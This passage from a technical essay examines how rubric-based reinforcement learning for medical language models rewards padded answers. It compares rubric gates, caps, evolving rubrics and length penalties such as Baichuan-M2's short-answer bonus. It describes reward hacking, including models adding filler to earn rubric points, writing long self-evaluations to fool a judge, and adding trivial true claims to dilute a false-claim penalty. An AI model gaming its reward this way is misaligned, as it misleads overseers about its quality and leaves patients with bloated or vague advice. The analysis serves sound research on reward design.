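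Lan and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that a combined score makes good and mediocre answers harder to tell apart, because it varies less between answers to the same question than the separate scores do. Its variance is 0.10, against 0.16 for communication quality and up to 0.20 for the other axes. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which stretches a narrow range of scores back out. The change in which answers rank highest is probably more important.

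### Gates, caps and the order of advice

Developers could also count optional items only if the answer meets the essential ones. In the calf-pain rubric, the essentials would be the same-day advice and the signs of an emergency. An answer that includes everything except the same-day advice currently scores 0.78. With this gate, it would keep only the 7 points for the emergency signs and score 0.16. The gate would protect urgent advice but wouldn't make answers shorter, because the original short and long answers both meet the essentials and would compare as they do now.

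ProRubric comes close to a gate, but it works only within each group of criteria. When a test extended this by putting all of a rubric's criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them. A gate should therefore still give credit for each essential item, even when it withholds the optional points. It also needs an accurate judge, since one mistaken award for an essential item could unlock all the optional points.

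A cap on optional credit would affect length more directly. Suppose the calf-pain rubric keeps 17 points for the essentials and 3 for plain language, but gives at most 8 for everything else. The maximum is then 28, and the short answer scores 0.71. The long answer scores 0.89 because it fails on plain language and most of its extra items earn nothing. The short answer with any two optional items added gets full marks, so a moderately detailed answer scores best.

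The model has no access to the rubric's items, however, so it may still write more than the cap was meant to encourage. If each extra sentence has a 30% chance of earning an optional item, the model needs about seven sentences, on average, to earn two. After that, extra sentences don't change the score unless they break another criterion.

Neither of these rules checks where the urgent advice appears. In one answer reproduced in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the first instruction to call 911 comes after 2,165 characters, or almost two minutes of reading. The two chest-pain answers tied at 0.89 because they contained the same advice in a different order. A 6-point criterion requiring the urgent instruction to come first would give the well-ordered answer 0.90 and the other 0.76. The judge would only have to check the order, which should be easier than deciding how much detail is too much.

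A model could learn to satisfy this criterion by opening every answer with an emergency warning. Rubrics for mild problems would therefore have to deduct points for needless alarm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a similar criterion (whether an answer addressed the main request before adding other material) in some of its evaluations, but did not train a model on that criterion alone.

### Rubrics that change during training

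A fixed rubric can't account for bad habits the model develops during training. MetaRubric pauses at intervals to revise criteria and change their weights. For example, it might replace "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location", so that a vague remark about regional differences no longer counts. A revision takes effect only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel and another check confirms that the criterion's meaning hasn't changed. MetaRubric revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria at least once during training.

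Preventing these updates lowered the HealthBench Hard accuracy score by 3.2 points. Restarting training with the final rubric and keeping it fixed gave a score of 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method. The final wording alone evidently wasn't enough to match the full method, although it's unclear from single training runs how much of the difference is due to chance.

These updates can't address a new kind of padding that no existing criterion covers, because revisions have to preserve the original meaning. The weight changes could even encourage longer answers, because MetaRubric gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the model often misses, and frequently omitted optional items could gain up to 20%. A developer who wants to control length would have to add new criteria as problems appear. Mahmoud and colleagues describe work on instruction following in which models wrote long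 evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and researchers proposed criteria to counter this.

The table shows which of these changes the studies discussed here have tried in medical training, and how the resulting answer lengths compared with those under ordinary additive scoring.

| Change | Tested in medical training? | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy appropriateness criterion | Yes | 9% shorter |
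| Three-state scoring | Yes | 9% shorter |
| MetaRubric's checks and updated rubrics | Yes | Not reported |
| ProRubric's groups and failure clauses | Yes | 16% shorter |
| Training on one axis at a time | Yes | Not reported |
| Gate for essential items | Only within groups | Not measured separately |
| Cap on optional credit | No | Unknown |
| Urgent advice must come first | No | Unknown |

### Whether penalties make answers thin or evasive

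Deducting points for mistakes could teach a model to say as little as possible. Under three-state scoring, a blank answer scores zero, which is better than the score for an answer with more errors than correct items. Vague statements are also fairly safe, because *ConRub-Med* instructs its judge not to mark an answer wrong just for being imprecise or too general. A model that is unsure of a dose might therefore write "take the usual amount", which is useless to a patient who doesn't know what that is.

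The size of the penalty determines how cautious the model should be. Suppose every statement is either correct or wrong. If a wrong statement loses as many points as a correct one earns, including a statement raises the expected score only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong statement loses three times as many points, the chance has to be above 75%. A higher threshold makes sense for drug doses, but it could also suppress a warning about an emergency to which the model assigns a low probability. Rubric authors could set larger penalties for claims that would be dangerous if wrong, and separate penalties for leaving out essential warnings.

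The wording of a criterion also matters, because one like "Does not mention antibiotics" gives points to any answer that leaves them out. *ConRub-Med* instructed the model that reviewed its criteria to rewrite or remove such items but keep useful criteria that require the answer to warn of a danger, such as that bupropion, an antidepressant, is unsafe for people with eating disorders.

So far, the penalties don't seem to have made answers thin. Answers trained with three-state scoring were still thousands of tokens long and scored higher on HealthBench Hard than those trained with ordinary marking. ProRubric's failure clauses barely changed coverage (35.0 with them, 34.9 without). Results for the heavy appropriateness criterion were less consistent. After additive training with it, coverage was slightly higher on the main judge's scores but 1.8 points lower on those of a judge from the training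 judge's family.

Physicians would still have to check for missing warnings and advice too vague to follow, because average coverage could hide both. They should include cases where the right reply is a short question, since a rubric designed for full explanations could wrongly score that reply as incomplete.

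## Length penalties in the training reward

A developer can also count an answer's tokens and put the number directly into the reward. The count is exact, takes little compute, and distinguishes long answers from longer ones even when all of them would fail a brevity criterion. But it doesn't measure content, so a length penalty needs some safeguard against the model cutting information patients need.

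### Baichuan-M2's bonus for short answers

*Baichuan-M2* describes the clearest medical example. For answers that qualify, the reward is:

reward = rubric score + 4 ÷ √L

L is the length of the output, and the rubric score runs from 0 to 1. An answer gets the bonus only if the scores of all the answers to the same question clear a quality threshold and the answer itself is among the better ones in the group.

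Without gates, a 16-token reply would earn a bonus of 1, as much as a perfect rubric score, so the model could score well by writing almost nothing. The group gate turns the bonus off for questions the model still answers badly, where shortening answers would be easier than learning the medicine. The individual gate keeps a poor short answer from earning the bonus just because the other answers were good.

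It's unclear how strict the gates are. The report's text refers to the 80th percentile, but its formula uses the 0.2 quantile, which is the 20th percentile. In a group of ten answers, the formula gives no bonus until about eight clear the threshold, and then about eight receive it. With the 80th percentile, two good answers would be enough, and only about two would receive the bonus. Giving the bonus to more answers can change the ranking. If both pass the gates, a 100-token answer with a rubric score of 0.60 gets a total of 1.00, while a 1,600-token answer with a score of 0.85 gets 0.95.

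Baichuan's developers plotted answer length and score on a random subset of HealthBench. With the bonus, answers got shorter while the score kept rising. The score comes from a rubric, so the curves can't show whether the model cut useful content that the rubric didn't cover. Medical experts also compared the finished model with gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred Baichuan-M2's communication in 67% of evaluations, partly because it was more concise. But the two models differ in many ways, so the bonus may not be the reason. Baichuan-M2 can still be wordy. Its sample answer to a resident who asks whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin to 20 units is more than 400 words long.

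### Why the pressure fades as answers grow

Suppose L counts tokens and the model adds a 25-token sentence, or about 100 characters of English. Meeting a 4-point item in the calf-pain rubric adds 0.089 (4 ÷ 45) to the reward. Ignoring the risk of a false claim, the sentence raises the expected reward if its chance of meeting such an item is greater than its length penalty divided by 0.089.

| Length before the sentence (tokens) | Bonus | Cost of the sentence | Chance needed |
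|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.042 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 7% |
| 1,600 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 1% |
| 6,400 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

The pressure is weakest where answers are longest. At 1,600 tokens, almost any sentence with a medical fact in it is worth a try.

This was deliberate in the original method, which Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed for mathematics in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*. Baichuan took its formula from that paper. Ling, Chen and colleagues treated a long output as a sign of a hard problem and wanted to leave the model room to reason. With a 7-billion-parameter model, outputs on easy problems shrank from 1,629 to 218 tokens, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On competition problems, outputs shrank from 12,816 to 9,056 tokens without losing accuracy. Length is a poorer guide to difficulty after rubric training, because even a simple question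 can get a very long answer.

Hidden reasoning probably weakens the bonus further. The *Baichuan-M2* report's training formula uses the same symbol for the total number of tokens the model generates, which suggests that L includes the reasoning. A 400-token answer after 1,200 tokens of reasoning would then have an L of 1,600, and adding a sentence to the patient-facing answer would reduce the bonus by about an eighth as much as the table gives for 400 tokens. The model could also earn the bonus by shortening its reasoning without changing the answer. Something similar happened in mathematics, where every answer to the easy problems had a separate reasoning section before training, but only 26 of 1,319 did afterward.

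The effect of a length penalty also depends on the training method. Ling and colleagues dropped GRPO because answers shrank very quickly and the model optimized length instead of accuracy. When all the answers to a question are equally good, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even a 25-token difference into a full-sized advantage. Baichuan-M2 omits that division, so small differences in the length bonus stay small.

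### A constant charge per character

A linear charge costs the same at every length:

reward = rubric score − c × L

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adjusts reported scores using the HealthBench length penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters. If a developer put the same penalty into the training reward, a 100-character sentence would lower the reward by 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. Under the calf-pain rubric, adding the sentence would still be worthwhile if it had more than about a 7% chance of meeting a 4-point item. The penalty and Baichuan-M2's bonus discourage extra text equally at about 400 tokens. The bonus has the stronger effect below that length, and the penalty has the stronger effect above it.

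The difference would have mattered in the strong-judge run by Mahmoud and colleagues, where answers nearly tripled in length. At four characters per token, that growth would have reduced Baichuan-M2's bonus by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The linear penalty would have subtracted 22 points, more than the 15-point rise in the model's share of presence-based points. Even under the linear penalty, the model would probably have written somewhat longer answers, because it could keep the additions that gained the most points and drop the rest.

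A length penalty set to HealthBench's slope only offsets the points that extra text adds on average on that benchmark. Rubrics that give more points for coverage need a larger penalty to get the same effect. If the penalty is too large, the model will start dropping items that physicians wanted.

### Budgets and group averages

A fixed budget leaves answers alone up to a certain length. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which describes a general-purpose reasoning model, penalizes only outputs that enter a buffer just before the maximum length. With a maximum M, a buffer B and a strength λ, such a penalty can be written as:

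penalty = λ × (L − (M − B)) ÷ B, for lengths between M − B and M

Suppose M is 800 tokens, B is 400 and λ is 0.2. The first 400 tokens carry no penalty. After that, each 25-token sentence lowers the reward by 0.0125, so it needs a 14% chance of meeting a 4-point item to offset the penalty. A budget like this prevents very long answers but doesn't discourage padding below 400 tokens, so a patient who needs two sentences may still get a page.

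Other methods compare each answer with the rest of its group. Ling and colleagues describe one by Arora and Zanette, also for mathematics, in which the reward for a correct answer is:

reward = 1 − α × S((L − average length) ÷ standard deviation of length)

S squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The developer doesn't have to choose a target length, because the answers to each question determine it. But the penalty doesn't account for how many tokens longer or shorter an answer is. With α at 0.2, an answer one standard deviation shorter than average scores 0.09 higher than an answer one standard deviation longer, whether the standard deviation is 40 tokens or 400. In the calf-pain rubric, being 80 tokens shorter could therefore be worth as much as a 4-point item.

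The pressure to shorten also does not stop, because even when every answer in the group is brief, the longest still gets the largest penalty. In Ling and colleagues' tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, outputs on the harder problems shortened sharply at the highest penalty strength, and accuracy fell significantly. Raising the constant in their own formula from 4 to 10 also lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems from 55.7% to 42.3%.

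### Quality floors

A developer could instead state the goal as a constraint:

minimize average length, subject to an average score of at least q

One way to train toward this is to start with a linear length penalty, raise it while the average score is above q, and lower it when the score drops below q. This avoids having to guess the right penalty in advance. However, a floor on the total score doesn't ensure that an answer includes any particular item, so the essential items need their own floor. For example, the calf-pain answer that omits only the same-day advice scores 0.78 and would pass a floor of 0.75.

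*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a rule of this kind for serious mistakes. Any answer with a safety-critical error scores zero, however short it is. Other answers lose 0.058 per 1,000 extra characters. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, this is 2.9 points in 100 for every 500 characters, almost the same as HealthBench's penalty. As a training reward, the rule would remove any benefit from shortening a dangerous answer. It would discourage a model from cutting a warning only if the judge counted the omission as a safety-critical error.

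*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the report on Baichuan-M2's successor, describes a softer gate, but for a penalty on false claims rather than length. The reward is the task score minus a factuality penalty, whose weight is close to 0 when the task score is below 0.75, one half at 0.85 and close to 1 above 0.95. With this training, the share of claims that a fact-checking system refuted fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1.

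A length penalty could use the same gate, but a large one would discourage the model from improving its answers. Suppose the full penalty for a long answer is 0.20. An answer with a task score of 0.80 would receive a reward of about 0.79, while an equally long answer with a score of 0.90 would receive only 0.72, because nearly the full penalty would apply to the better answer. Baichuan-M3 mostly avoids this problem because its penalty is usually only a few hundredths. Baichuan-M2 avoids it by adding a bonus instead, so passing the gate always raises the reward.

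### Medical models since Baichuan-M2

Baichuan seems to have moved away from the bonus. The *Baichuan-M3* report finds that the earlier rubric training tended to produce "passive verbosity", defensive templates and invented details, and attributes these to rubrics written from the question alone. The bonus evidently didn't solve the verbosity, though the report doesn't assess it separately. The report's reward for health advice has no length term.

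Baichuan-M3 instead adds criteria during training. A language model looks for defects in high-scoring answers and drafts criteria against them, and human experts check the drafts. A criterion is added to the rubric only if the model being trained often breaks it, and is removed once that model reliably follows it. These criteria can target a specific kind of padding that a token count can't identify. But if a criterion against some habit is removed, the original incentive could bring the habit back.

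For multi-turn consultations, Baichuan-M3 also penalizes repetition at the turn where it occurs. A severe fault such as repetition can cut that turn's reward to about a tenth of its value without changing the reward for other turns. A penalty on total length would discourage useful questions as well as repeated ones.

The report also describes how a penalty based on the proportion of false claims can reward padding, because the model can lower the penalty by adding true but trivial claims. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten true ones cuts the proportion from 20% to 10%. To counter this, Baichuan-M3 groups claims with the same meaning and gives more weight to those most central to the answer. The developers also warn that strict penalties can teach a model to shorten its answers to avoid being wrong.

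Other developers have left length out of the reward. In the final rubric stage for KMed-31B, a model by the Korean company NAVER, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the model a score of 51.5 on HealthBench Hard before any length adjustment, the highest among the models it compares, and lists 49.7 for the newer Baichuan-M4. Neither raw score separates out the effect of longer answers.

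*Health-SCORE* got shorter answers without a length penalty, with one brevity criterion among its 29. The reasoning also shrank, from an average of 536 tokens to 422, even though the judge didn't receive it. Baichuan-M2's curves therefore remain the main medical evidence for including length directly in the reward, and they cover only one model and one design.

### Which sentences a penalty removes

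A length penalty subtracts the same amount for any 100 characters. In the calf-pain answer, cutting the sentence about breathlessness reduces the penalty by 0.006, and so does cutting the one about stretching on flights. But cutting the breathlessness sentence also loses the 7-point emergency item, which lowers the reward by 0.156, so the reward strongly favors keeping that warning. If the rubric's author forgot to include a useful warning, deleting it from the answer raises the reward.

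Lenient judges also weaken the incentive to keep content the rubric lists. In Fan and Yoon's deletion test, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of criteria after the supporting text was removed. At that rate, deleting the content behind a 4-point item lowers the rubric reward by 0.016 on average (0.089 × 0.18). If that content takes 300 characters, deleting it reduces the length penalty by 0.018, so the model earns a higher total reward by removing something the rubric asked for.

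A length penalty should first remove repetition and filler, which add no reward. Reasons and background would probably go next, since judges often accept a recommendation without the reason that the criterion requires. Stock disclaimers should last longest because they take few words and match many criteria. The effect on safety-netting is less certain. A specific warning takes more words than "See a doctor if it gets worse," so the penalty favors the vague sentence if a judge accepts it.

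The available evidence is thin and doesn't settle whether a length penalty removes repetition before it removes needed content. In the sample mathematics problem from Ling and colleagues, the original model solves the problem twice and the trained one solves it once, so repetition was cut first in that case. Excessive cutting is also easier to detect in mathematics, where a wrong final answer reveals it at once, than in medical answers, where a missing warning may go unnoticed.

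In an example from *Health-SCORE*, a user asks the model to reformat notes about a child's ear infection. The original model invents examination findings and adds advice to seek immediate care if symptoms worsen. The trained model leaves out both, and the score rises from −0.25 to 0.82. Leaving them out is right for this task because neither was in the notes. But a parent asking about the same child would need the advice, so a model has to learn when to include it.

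*MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating AI agents, tried to control the cuts with instructions instead of training. Its rule was "Cut verbosity, never content". The agents could remove filler, introductions and headings above single sentences, but not doses, time windows, warning signs or possible diagnoses. Average answer length on HealthBench Professional fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score improved. The score is adjusted for length, so the shorter answers would have added 4.7 points with no change in content.

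The system's answers below 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, against 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. *MDIA* attributes this to missing key items. The questions may explain some of the gap, because the effect appeared mostly in deliberately adversarial or difficult cases. Researchers could find out what a length penalty removes by training the same model with and without one, then having physicians label every sentence that disappears as filler, background, reason or warning.

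### Charges that depend on the question, the reader and the urgency

A single charge treats a question about a blister like one about five interacting drugs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) offers a way to make it more specific. For questions that call for brief answers, it measures how many characters a reply has beyond a minimal sufficient answer to that question. A reward could charge only for this excess:

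reward = rubric score − c × (L − minimal length), if L is above the minimum

Once an answer is down to the minimum length, cutting more earns no reward, so the length penalty doesn't encourage the model to remove the last warning. To set that minimum, physicians would have to write or check a minimal answer for each training question, and each one would have to include safety-netting.

Giving each question its own reference length would not affect training if the length penalty is linear. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses a different reference length for each type of task, which is sensible for comparing models. But in training, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so any amount added equally to all the answers to a question cancels out. To affect training, the penalty per character has to change, or the penalty has to apply only above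 some minimum length.

*Apriel-Reasoner* varies the length penalty with difficulty, relaxing it on problems the model seldom solves. The medical equivalent would be to relax it when rubric scores are low. This could easily go wrong, because rubrics with long lists of minor items also produce low scores, and they already reward padding the most. A physician's rating of how much explanation the case needs would be a better guide.

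Comprehension tests with patients would be a sounder basis than HealthBench's slopes for setting different length penalties for different readers, especially people with limited health literacy. The slopes might suggest a penalty for clinicians about half as large as the one for the general public, but they measure what earns rubric points, not what readers can use.

In an emergency, the number of words before the urgent instruction matters more than the total length. With a penalty of 0.002 for each of those words, the chest-pain answer that puts 62 words before "Call an ambulance now" would lose about 0.12, while the longer version that opens with the instruction would lose nothing. To apply this penalty, the judge would have to find the instruction and decide whether the case is urgent.
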